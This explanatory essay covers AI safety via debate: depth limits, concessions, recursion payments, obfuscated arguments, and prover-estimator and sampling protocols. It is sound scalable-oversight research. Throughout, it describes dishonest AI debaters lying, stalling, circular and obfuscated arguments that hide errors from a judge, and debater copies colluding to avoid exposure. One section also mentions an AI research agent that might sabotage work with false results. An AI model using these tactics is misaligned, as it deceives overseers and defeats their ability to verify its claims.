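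Christiano responded to the problem of the last word by saying that the judge shouldn't believe an unsupported claim just because nobody had time to attack it. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" when no levels remain, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the connection between them are self-evident. The judge should therefore trust a final claim that 16 digits add up to 71 no more than a claim that they add up to 70.

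Demski proposed ending the debate at random instead, so that a claim would face the same expected amount of scrutiny whenever a debater made it. Christiano thought debate wouldn't work that way. His rule depends on the judge knowing how many levels an opponent had left when declining to challenge a claim.

#### Errors below the limit

Some errors may lie deeper than any practical debate can reach. Demski gave the example of a circular argument whose loop is longer than the debate. A dishonest debater could also keep adding support that never reaches anything the judge can check, or build a very deep argument tree with the flaw near the bottom. In the disputed sum, the flaw is only three levels out of reach.

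Christiano replied that a judge who can't tell whether the last subclaim is true should be equally careful about every claim that depends on it. A debater who says "I don't know but I suspect X" then gives a better answer than one who is certain of X. This prevents a truncated debate from producing false confidence, though the judge still doesn't learn whether the total is 4,600 or 4,664.

Extra levels would reveal the error, but only because the honest debater in this example always knows which half is wrong. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar count in which the debaters can only estimate the larger ranges. The dishonest debater spreads the error evenly, and the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute. Each guess leaves out about half of the remaining errors.

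With 64 separate errors, about one would be left in the disputed part after six guesses. After nine, the chance that any remained would be only about one in eight, so a judge who checked the last pair perfectly would usually find nothing wrong. The three extra levels therefore make things worse for a debater who has to guess.

#### Can a different score replace the missing levels?

In the December 2020 essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski returned to the last-word problem and suggested a new way to score debates that end at random. After each turn, the judge considers the new argument as if nobody will answer it. If it convincingly defeats the previous argument, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two.

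In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The second AI objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains a point and the first loses two. The first AI then replies that a friend would take the kitten, which reverses the scores for the next turn. The second AI has no honest answer and concedes.

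The larger penalty is meant to stop debaters from lying in the hope that the debate will end before anyone can reply. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent always exposes the lie if the debate continues. With a one-point penalty for exposure, a lie that earns one point would gain the debater 0.1 points on average (1 − 0.9). With a two-point penalty, the debater would lose 0.8 points on average (1 − 1.8).

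Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that the penalty can also discourage honest debaters. A debater who exposes a lie gains one point but loses two if the liar gives a convincing false reply. If the chance of such a reply is above 50%, conceding to the lie is safer.

Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game separates true arguments from false ones. If liars eventually run out of convincing replies, and the debate is long enough to reach that point, the honest debater gets the last word and wins under ordinary scoring. Demski largely agreed and withdrew the case for the new scores. In the sum of 1,024 digits, liars run out of replies after nine halvings, but they still have one after six, whichever score is used.

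### What a concession tells the judge

A debate can also end before the limit because nobody contests the remaining objections. In this case, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that the other claims had no obvious objections they would have accepted.

The team was "pretty sure" that this was the wrong way to read a concession. If the dishonest debater currently has a 10% chance of winning, any objection with a better than 10% chance of success is worth raising. The honest debater should contest the objection only if they are more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after conceding.

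Suppose the judge would accept an objection only 15% of the time. If the honest debater disputes it, the whole debate depends on that dispute, which they have an 85% chance of winning. If they can concede it and still have a 90% chance of winning the debate, they will concede. The judge then concludes that the objection was probably valid, even though debating it would most likely have shown the opposite.

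How judges interpret concessions is hard to correct because that interpretation and the debaters' decisions depend on each other. If judges start to treat concessions as weak evidence, conceding hurts a debater less, so debaters will concede more often, which changes what a judge can infer from a concession. At a limit of zero, debaters have no chance to concede, so the judge can't draw the same conclusion from an unanswered objection as at higher limits.

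In other formats, debaters have too little reason to concede. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* notes that when one model proposes, another criticizes and a judge decides, conceding makes no sense unless the rules reward it. Recursion payments instead penalize continuing, by deducting a small part of a debater's score.

### Declining to answer

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, the judge may think that one debater did a much better job and still stay at 50–50, because the arguments haven't established the answer. Bowman accepts that many debates will end without a result, as long as the judge is right when a debate does produce one. On this approach, the judge would give no total for the 1,024 digits.

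The debaters still need a score if the debate is part of their training. Shah suggests that when the judge says "I don't know", the debaters could split the reward or get nothing. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes Kovařík's argument for why this choice matters, in which a debater notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

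Suppose the debater has a 50% chance of winning if it stays silent. Pointing out the flaw would raise that to 55% if the judge followed the explanation, but there is a 10% chance that the judge will be confused, so the debater would win 49.5% of the time. If confusion leads to a draw worth half a win, pointing out the flaw is worth 54.5% of a win, which is better than staying silent. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, it is worth only 49.5%, and the debater does better to stay silent.

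The disputed sum has the same problem. If an unresolved debate is a draw, a liar can always get half a win by keeping the dispute going through six halvings. If both sides lose, the honest objector has no reason to dispute 4,664, because the dispute will never reach a pair of digits and objecting will score nothing, the same as conceding. If the objector concedes, the judge receives a false total that nobody has challenged.

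*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes abstention in a broader argument for safety. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent with debate to make it honest.

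The sketch is based on prover-estimator debate, which requires stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not change the overall answer. If a question is unstable, the protocol returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore consider instability a problem for usefulness more than for safety, but acknowledge that the protocol wouldn't be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions were unstable. They don't yet know how to show that most questions are stable, and leave that part of the evidence blank.

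They also suggest that the company debate each of the agent's finished research papers several times and use a paper only if it came out as true every time. This extra check works if the individual verdicts are better than chance. If every debate hit its limit and ended in an independent coin toss, true and false papers alike would pass five debates only about 3% of the time.

Stability is a separate condition from the depth limit, since a question can be unstable even if the debate has plenty of levels left. But both depend on how precise the answer must be. The exact total of 1,024 digits is unstable because one wrong digit changes it. Whether the total is above 4,000 is much more stable, since the true total is 600 higher.

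The judge could also answer this coarser question within the limit of six halvings. Suppose the judge can't add 16 digits but can recognize any sum that is more than nine too high. A proposer who successfully defends 4,600 against a capable objector could then have overstated the sum of each of the 64 groups by at most nine, or 576 altogether. The judge still couldn't confirm the exact total, but could conclude that it was at least 4,024.

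## Can the debaters decide when to stop?

A cap of six halvings ends every dispute at the same depth, even if one more halving would settle it. In 2020, the OpenAI team let the debaters partly decide when to stop. To take the debate down another level, a debater gives up a small part of their score, called a recursion payment, and in return chooses the next subclaim.

### The problem of looping

Someone has to choose which disputed subclaim the debate moves to. In the 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues gave this choice to the dishonest debater, as the worst case. A milder option is to let each side propose a subclaim and toss a coin. Either way, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they get to choose.

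A coin toss does little to stop this. With the list of 1,024 digits, the honest debater needs nine halvings to reach a pair that the judge can add. If the dishonest debater uses every toss they win to go back to the total of the whole list, the honest debater has to win nine tosses in a row, which takes 1,022 rounds on average. A fixed depth limit would end the loop, but it would also truncate the debate, which is what the dishonest debater wanted.

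### How recursion payments work

After each round, each side says whether it would pay to go down another level.

- If neither will pay, the debate ends.
- If one will pay, that debater chooses where the debate goes next.
- If both will pay, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

A debater pays for the right to choose the next subclaim, so the examples below assume that only the debater who chooses has to pay. Under the 2019 rules, a debater who was already losing could contest one objection after another without a further penalty. With payments, each detour lowers that debater's score, and the honest debater can choose the next subclaim whenever the opponent won't pay.

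The debate still needs a depth limit, in case a debater keeps accepting the penalty for continuing. A debater who repeatedly accepts it for disputes that don't resolve before the limit loses.

### Circular and endless arguments

A circular argument can look sound at every step. A judge might be able to check whether one equation follows from another, but not whether either is true. A dishonest debater could then argue that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. Each equation follows from the other, but both are false. These numbers are too small to fool anyone, but the same trick could work with equations too long for the judge to calculate.

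The debate keeps a record of the claims made so far, so if a circular argument returns to an earlier claim before the debate ends, an opponent can point out the repetition. If the debate ends first, the best we can hope for is a stalemate, or a judge who favors a debater who warned early on that there wasn't enough time to settle the question.

A participant in an online discussion objected that payments seem to make this worse, because an honest debater who has to pay for every step around the circle to expose it is penalized instead of the dishonest one. A supporter of payments replied that the honest debater shouldn't follow the circle at all. By default, the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters agree on it, so the honest debater can give a different answer and refuse to pay. If the dishonest debater also refuses, the debate ends with two competing answers, and the judge has no reason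 to trust the false one. If the dishonest debater pays, they spend their score going around their own circle and lose because they never reach a claim they can win.

When the dishonest debater disputes a true claim, the honest debater pays to defend it. To defend the total of 4,600, the honest debater pays for each of the nine halvings needed to reach a pair of digits.

An argument can also go on forever without repeating itself. Suppose the 1,024 digits are the start of an endless list. The dishonest debater says that they add up to 4,664 because the first 1,025 digits add up to 4,670 and the last of those is a 6. The first 1,025 add up to 4,670 because the first 1,026 add up to 4,673 and the last of those is a 3, and so on. Each total covers one more digit than the one before. The judge can check each subtraction, but every total is 64 too high.

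The supporter of payments expected the same rule to work here. An answer supported only by an endless argument would count for no more than an answer with no argument, so it would lose to an answer with a finite argument and draw with another unsupported answer.

That draw is a gap in the scheme. If neither side has an argument that ends, neither will pay, and the judge has two answers and no reason to choose between them. This is safe as long as the judge treats the question as unanswered. But then a debater who knows the truth and can't demonstrate it scores no better than one who made something up, so training doesn't reward telling the truth in these cases.

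### The payment as a depth limit

Suppose a debater gains one point for winning, loses one point for losing, and gets zero if the debate stops without a verdict. Each level deducts *c* points. An honest debater who is sure of winning after *m* levels scores 1 − *mc* points. Defending the claim is only worthwhile if *mc* is less than 1, so the deduction itself limits the depth to about 1/*c* levels.

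A debater who is less sure of winning will stop sooner. If their chance of winning the last dispute is *p*, their expected gain before payments is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. With a 75% chance, that is half a point, so the limit is half what it would be if they were certain to win.

The table applies this to lists of digits, where each halving is one level and the judge can add the last pair. It counts only levels that leave the debater with a positive expected score.

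| Payment per level | Levels worth paying for if sure to win | Longest list | Levels worth paying for with a 75% chance | Longest list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 1,048,576 digits | 9 | 1,024 digits |
| 0.10 | 9 | 1,024 digits | 4 | 32 digits |
| 0.15 | 6 | 128 digits | 3 | 16 digits |
| 0.30 | 3 | 16 digits | 1 | 4 digits |

Deducting 0.15 points for each halving brings back the limit of six. The rules still allow a seventh, but no debater who plans ahead would start an argument that needed it. A dishonest debater who knows the size of the deduction can safely dispute any true total whose proof would require more than a point in deductions.

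The limit is less strict once a debate is under way, because debaters can't recover the points they have already lost. An honest debater might expect to need six levels, with a penalty of 0.15 points each, and then find after the sixth that three more remain. It makes sense to continue, because the remaining penalties total 0.45 points and winning earns a full point. The debater wins but finishes with −0.35 points, which is worse than if they had never started.

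Penalizing each level also favors wide arguments over deep ones. At 0.05 points per level, the penalty for a set of a million entries would be a full point with two branches per level, which requires 20 levels, but only 0.15 with a hundred branches, which requires three. Debaters would choose the wide argument even if the judge struggled to check whether a hundred subclaims supported the claim above them. A penalty on depth therefore needs a separate limit on branching.

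### How large should the payment be?

A small payment leaves room for long, true arguments, but it also does little to deter stalling. When both debaters are willing to pay, the random draw brings back the coin toss from the looping example. Each debater would pay about 511 times on average before the honest one reached a pair of digits. At 0.05 points per level, each would spend more than 25 points on a dispute over one point.

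One debater would give up long before then, but not necessarily the liar. If the honest debater gives up, the liar gets a draw instead of a loss, so both sides have a point to gain by holding out. A debater who pays without making progress loses, and this rule protects the honest debater. To apply it when both sides have paid, the judge has to work out from the record who kept dragging the debate back.

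The right penalty per level is harder to find under the revised rules because they score probabilities, so the amount at stake varies. One claim in the OpenAI rules has a 98% chance of being true, but the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. One way to score the debaters is to compare the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater, who says 98%, then scores 0.02 less than the dishonest one if the claim is true and 5.3 more if it is false, for an average gain of about 0.086. If the penalty is 0.05 per level, that gain covers one level but not two. If the dishonest debater had said 99%, the average gain would be only 0.004, too little to justify using even one level to correct the figure.

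This keeps the judge from spending time on trivial disagreements. It also lets a dishonest debater exaggerate a little without being challenged, and exaggerate more when the correction would take several levels.

Payments also affect what the judge can learn from silence. Under Christiano's judging rule, a debater who leaves a claim unchallenged didn't expect to gain much by challenging it. If a challenge would take two levels at 0.05 each, a debater who stays silent probably thinks their chance of winning is below 55%. If it would take nine levels, they might stay silent even if they thought their chance was 70%. The judge therefore learns least from silence when the argument is long, which is when they most need help, and they may not know how long a challenge would have been.

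Debaters who know that a claim is false, but not why, have even less reason to make a recursion payment. Suppose one of eight subclaims, three levels down, contains an error, and the honest debater has to guess which branch to follow at each level. They have a one in eight chance of finding the error. If they lose whenever they miss it, their expected score is −0.75 before any payment, so they will stay silent even though they are certain the error exists. The OpenAI team acknowledged that the revised rules, including recursion payments, did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

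Even when payments work, debaters may get too little practice at deep debates. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises this problem for its own scoring system, in which honest players concede as soon as they can. Early concessions leave less training data from the later parts of the game, where players learn to defeat dishonest objections. If debaters rarely pay for a third or fourth level, they may not be good enough at those levels for the threat of going deeper to keep an opponent honest.

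### Where does the payment go?

The original game is zero-sum, but it stops being zero-sum if debaters spend points that go to neither of them. After nine levels at 0.05 points each, an honest winner has 0.55 points and the loser has −1, a combined loss of 0.45. If neither had spent any points, they would have drawn and lost nothing.

Kovařík argues in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that debate depends on the zero-sum assumption, and that changes that look helpful may violate it. One concern is that debaters will have to weigh pointing out a flaw against keeping their combined score high. Two copies of the same model would score better on average if they never gave up points to extend the debate and always accepted a draw. This agreement would be fragile, because a debater with a winning argument could still gain by breaking it, but in a zero-sum game they would have no reason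 to make it.

Giving the deducted points to the opponent would make the game zero-sum again. The liar would receive 0.45 points from the honest debater and finish with −0.55 instead of −1, so liars would lose less when their lies took longer to expose.

### Returning to the original claim

Christiano described a further change in July 2020, in a reply to Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020). In the new version, a dispute about a subclaim no longer decides the whole debate. Once the debaters settle the subclaim, they return to the original claim. They can then make new arguments, and one of them may realize they should concede. A debater who made an untenable claim earlier must eventually incur a penalty for it, on top of whatever they won or lost in the subclaim dispute. Christiano didn't expect this short description to be clear and promised a fuller account later.

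One advantage is that an honest debater could recover from a mistake. Suppose they correctly give the total as 4,600 but say that the halves add up to 2,310 and 2,290, when each adds up to 2,300. The opponent challenges the first half and wins that point. Under the 2019 rules, the opponent would then win the whole debate, even though the total was right. If the debate returned to the total, the honest debater could correct both halves and continue to defend 4,600.

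A liar would get the same second chance. After losing a dispute about the first half, they could return to the false total of 4,664 and say that the halves are 2,300 and 2,364. The honest debater would then have to work down through the second half too. Without a penalty for the original claim, the liar could keep giving new false breakdowns and lose only a minor dispute each time.

A separate penalty also gives a debater a reason to stop lying partway through. If one defeat decides everything, a debater who has told a lie has to defend it to the end. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* similarly argues for adding up scores during the debate, so that a debater who loses points for one dishonest answer has no extra reason to give another.

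However, returning to earlier claims could undo the saving from following a single path. If the debaters can examine two subclaims under every claim, a debate with six levels could end in as many as 64 separate disputes for the judge to settle. Christiano's reply specifies neither the size of the penalty nor a limit on the number of returns. Under the revised rules that the OpenAI team described in December 2020, the winner of the final round still won the debate.

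## What does each extra level cost, and does it make the verdict safer?

Under the 2019 OpenAI rules, each level adds at most 1,000 characters to the transcript. That is about 170 words, or 42 seconds of reading at 240 words a minute. A judge who spends half of the ten minutes reading and half thinking can get through seven rounds, which means six levels. If every argument contains four claims, six levels are enough to reach any of 4,096 claims at the bottom of the tree. A seventh level takes another 42 seconds and raises that number to 16,384.

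Extra branches reduce the number of levels, but they also take up space. With 16 subclaims in a 250-character argument, a debater would have about 15 characters for each. If the rules instead gave every subclaim a fixed amount of space, the judge's reading would grow with *q* × *d*, the number of subclaims offered along the path. A debater can reach one of 4,096 claims in twelve levels with two branches or in six levels with four, and the judge reads 24 subclaims either way. With 16 branches, the debater needs only three levels, but the judge reads 48 subclaims.

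### What a fixed limit rules out

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, to work out what a debate gains from each extra statement. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without a debate, this judge can answer only questions in a class called P. If Alice may make one statement, she can offer a solution for the judge to check, so the judge can answer questions in a larger class called NP. If Bob may then reply, the judge can also settle questions such as whether Alice has a plan that works whatever Bob does next.

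Each extra statement adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply" to the condition for winning. The problems that debates with a fixed number of statements can decide make up the polynomial hierarchy. A limit of ten statements reaches its tenth level, however long the question is. If the limit can grow as a polynomial in the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no separate limit on time.

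Counting primes shows why the limit has to grow. Twenty halvings are enough for a range of about a million, but a range that runs up to a number with 1,000 binary digits needs about 1,000. A limit of 20 would hardly narrow that dispute. Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, because they assume the debaters can solve any problem the game gives them.

### How little the judge has to read

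The judge doesn't have to read every level. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must look up, in the question and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. In the paper's circuit example, walking down through the gates takes at most the circuit's depth plus 1 bits, and checking a single gate takes at most the base-2 logarithm of the circuit's size, plus 3 bits. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to read which gate the second debater chose, and the other three bits are that gate's value and its two inputs.

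The judge also needs a minimum number of queries. Each bit they look up has two possible values, which can lead them to different bits next, so the number of bits they could reach at most doubles with each query. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes about 20 queries. Even if the judge chooses some queries at random, the minimum can't fall below about 17.

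Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is. Their upper limit rises very slowly with the work needed to reach a verdict, and is 43 queries if the judge's own procedure would take a trillion logic gates. The limit stays this low because the debaters can do the judge's reasoning too. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, Bob points to a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. Even an extra level that doubled the judge's work would therefore raise the limit by only one query.

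This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a faulty step if there is one. It also counts bits, but a person who looks up one sentence may have to read several others to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with limited computing power can keep the number of queries this low, and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

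### When neither debater can find the error

A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limited computing power with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, as in RSA encryption. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test, a quick calculation, to see that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

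The search for factors only has to go up to the number's square root, and exactly one of the number's two prime factors is below that. If the dishonest debater divides the search into 4,096 ranges and claims that each contains no prime factor, 4,095 of the claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false, but would have to break the encryption to find out which.

A judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because factors are hard to find even when they exist. But a liar can build a similar argument for any false claim F. The liar chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, "A implies F" is false in formal logic exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the two subclaims is false, but a debater who is unsure about A can't tell which. The liar then defends both subclaims in the same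 way, using two more 50–50 statements, B and C.

```
F (false)
├── A
│   ├── B implies A                      <- false if A is false and B is true
│   └── If B implies A, then A           <- false if A is false and B is false
└── A implies F
    ├── C implies (A implies F)          <- false if A is true and C is true
    └── If C implies (A implies F),
        then A implies F                 <- false if A is true and C is false
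```

Only one of the four statements at the bottom is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After twelve levels, only one of 4,096 statements is false, so a judge who checks one and finds it true has learned almost nothing about F.

Real arguments can go wrong in the same way without such an artificial structure, as debaters found when they built argument trees for physics problems. In 2019, Beth Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She knew that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that it would squirt farther from one of them. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

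The judge might have preferred the simpler argument about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because the debate was supposed to spare judges from weighing two large arguments. They thought a method that settles one small claim is more likely to keep working on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

#### Why more halvings can hide the error

A debater who has to guess which half is wrong leaves out about half of the remaining errors at each level. If an argument has *k* errors scattered among many more than *k* leaves, about one error is left after log₂(*k*) halvings, and each further halving roughly halves the chance that any remain. With 64 errors, that chance is at most 1 in 1,024 after 16 halvings.

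If the honest debater follows a random path, the chance of ending at a false leaf is the share of leaves that are false. Adding levels doesn't change this chance if the number of errors grows as fast as the number of leaves. But if one error is enough to make the whole argument false, the liar needs only one in a tree of any size. With *q* branches at each level and *d* levels, a random path finds that error about once in *q*^*d* debates. In a tree with 4,096 leaves, catching one lie takes about 4,096 debates, so the judge might as well check every leaf.

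During training, a liar who loses only once in 4,096 debates has little reason to stop lying. An extra level makes the verdict safer if the honest debater can tell which subclaim contains the error at each level, but less safe if they have to guess and the liar needs only one error.

### Stability

To make guessing useful, the rules can require arguments that fail only if many subclaims are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with stability, written *ρ*. A breakdown is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the answer to the main claim has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong, however the errors are combined.

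When Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, about a quarter of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. An adversary could therefore overturn it by giving each of the 66 about a 25% chance of being wrong, as long as enough of them were always wrong together. This makes *ρ* about 4, and about the same for thousands of papers with the same split.

If every subclaim has to be true, one false subclaim is enough to make the main claim false, so *ρ* equals *q*. With eight subclaims, the main claim can be certain to be false even when each subclaim has only a one in eight chance of being false. This is why the error in the argument about prime numbers is hard to find.

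### How prover-estimator debate works

In most recursive debates, Bob has to find the false subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses marginal probabilities, which describe each subclaim separately. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it. Under the corrected rules, the debate works like this:

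1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If this matches Alice's answer, she gets a small reward of 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1).
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
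5. A random draw selects one of these combinations, and an agreed rule works out what it implies for the main claim. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. The number of points depends on the size of the difference, and Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat with stakes *ρ* times higher.
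7. At the lowest level, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw. Alice has to supply the evidence for this ruling without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to the dispute.

With three levels and a *ρ* of 2, the reward is 1/16 of a point in the opening round, then 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 in the following rounds.

#### What happens to a hidden error

Suppose Alice says that a number is prime, although both debaters know it isn't. For each of eight ranges, she claims that the range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 7/8 chance of being true.

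Alice gains nothing from the consistency check in step 5, because every combination that Bob considers possible contains one false claim and so implies that the number isn't prime. She then picks a range for the judge to check and says that 7/8 is too low. If the range contains no factor, which happens seven times out of eight, she gains 1/8 of a point. Otherwise, she loses 7/8 of a point, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says that 7/8 is too high. In an ordinary recursive debate in which Bob had to guess the range, Alice would have won seven times out of eight.

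Now suppose the number really is prime, and Bob gives the same estimates to cast doubt on it. Alice again says 7/8 is too low, and this time she gains 1/8 of a point whichever range she picks. Bob was completely wrong about the number but loses only 1/8 of a point, because he spread his error over eight subclaims. If Alice breaks those down further, he can make his errors even smaller. The stakes have to rise by a factor of *ρ* at each level so that catching a small error at the bottom outweighs anything an honest Alice lost earlier.

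#### What the estimator has to compute

If Alice can give a stable argument and answer all of its subclaims, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. A capable Bob can limit any Alice to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error *η*. An Alice who always lies therefore earns at most *η*. The gap between honesty and constant lying is about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), and each extra level divides it by *ρ*.

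The gap is useful only if *η* is smaller than the gap, and reducing *η* takes more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob's strategy needs at most *O*(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/*η*²) steps, each of which may consult a copy of Alice. *n* is the length of the question in bits, and *O* means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

The steep dependence on *q* comes from the number of possible combinations of answers, which is 256 for eight subclaims. Bob can't avoid these combinations by giving each subclaim its own probability. If each subclaim independently had a 7/8 chance of being true, all eight would be true with 34% probability, contradicting his certainty that the number is not prime.

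The proof builds Bob's strategy from estimates that start with equal probabilities for all combinations. Whenever Alice can distinguish these estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove her advantage, and a limited number of adjustments is enough. But nobody could run this procedure, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Training still has to find him, which was difficult in Guan and Hou's experiment. Because the proof also builds Bob for one particular Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to her, so that he can adapt as her strategy changes.

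### Is it better to go deeper or wider?

Suppose Alice can arrange an argument with 4,096 leaves in several ways. The table keeps *ρ* at 2, its value when a claim needs more than half of its subclaims to be true and all of them are. It sets *η* equal to the gap in rewards and leaves out *n* and the constant factor, so the bounds are useful only for comparison.

| Branching (*q*) | Depth (*d*) | Subclaims that must be true | Reward gap, about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) | *ρ*^*d* | Estimator bound if *ρ* = 2 | Estimator bound if all subclaims must be true (*ρ* = *q*) |
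|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 of 2 | 1/8,192 | 4,096 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 of 4 | 1/128 | 64 | 9.7 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 of 8 | 1/32 | 16 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 of 16 | 1/16 | 8 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

When *ρ* is 2, the bound is smallest with four branches and six levels. Two branches need six more levels, which makes the reward gap 64 times smaller. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the smaller gap alone multiplies the bound by 4,096. With 16 branches, the gap is larger, but the 2^(3*q*) term is about 69 billion times larger than with four.

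These are upper bounds, so a practical estimator might need far less computation, and the best shape could be different. They also depend on *ρ* staying the same as the number of branches changes, which is reasonable to assume if the extra subclaims are independent evidence and a few of them can be wrong. If every subclaim is essential, *ρ* rises with *q*, and two branches have the smallest bound, as the last column shows.

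The wider trees do reduce the number of debates needed for training. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to produce a useful signal. That is 4,096 debates with two branches, as many as with random guessing, but 64 with four branches and 8 with 16. Since the judge rules once in each debate, a company short of human judges might accept a wider argument even though the estimator needs more computation.

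Each extra level multiplies the estimator bound by about *ρ*² and the number of leaves by *q*. With *ρ* at 2 and four branches, both grow about fourfold per level, so the bound never falls below the number of leaves. The proof guarantees a saving in computation only if *q* is greater than *ρ*², and even then only for very large trees. At 4,096 leaves, writing out every leaf would take much less computation than any bound in the table.

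Depth also makes the guarantee's conditions harder to meet. To ensure that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, the theorem requires *η* to be 1% of the reward gap, which multiplies all the bounds by 10,000. It also requires that Alice's argument rarely be unstable or contain subclaims she can't answer. With *ρ* at 2, each problem may affect at most one question in 1,600 at three levels, one in 12,800 at six, and one in 819,200 at twelve. The guarantee could still hold if more questions had these problems, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

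### Catching lies by sampling

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probability estimates with a simpler task. To test whether Alice's breakdown is too sensitive, Bob calculates *ρ* from her answers to the subclaims and the rule that combines them. If the breakdown passes, he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice's main claim is false, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

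Over *d* levels, Bob therefore has at least a 1/*ρ*^*d* chance of catching a lie. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, that minimum is one in 64. The company can repeat the debate, and 293 debates are enough to catch the lie with 99% probability. A fourth level raises the number of debates to 1,177. By comparison, checking every leaf in the three-level tree of published papers, with 99 branches at each node, would take 970,299 rulings.

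If Alice is honest and her argument is stable, she wins every one of these debates, so a single loss is enough to expose a liar. But this assumes the judge is always right about the last subclaim. If the judge mistakenly ruled against an honest Alice in 1% of debates, independently each time, she would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293. A real system would have to compare Alice's loss rate with the judge's normal error rate, and this becomes harder as extra levels make debates less likely to catch a real lie.

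This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question, while the earlier protocol's applies to the average over many. Bob can also use the same strategy against every possible Alice, so he doesn't need to learn a new one whenever she changes hers. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that better rules can't remove the need for more judgements as depth increases, if the debate can only ask for human judgements and can't use knowledge of how people reach them. To be right at least 95% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* judgements, including any that Bob predicts for himself. This applies if every leaf asks a different question and every step has a *ρ* at least that high. With a *ρ* of 4, each extra level quadruples the minimum. If every subclaim must be true, the minimum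 is close to the number of leaves in the whole tree.

### Writing out the whole argument

If Bob has to consider nearly every leaf anyway, Alice can write them all down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) takes this approach. "Doubly-efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an impractical amount of time. In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob reads it all and points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

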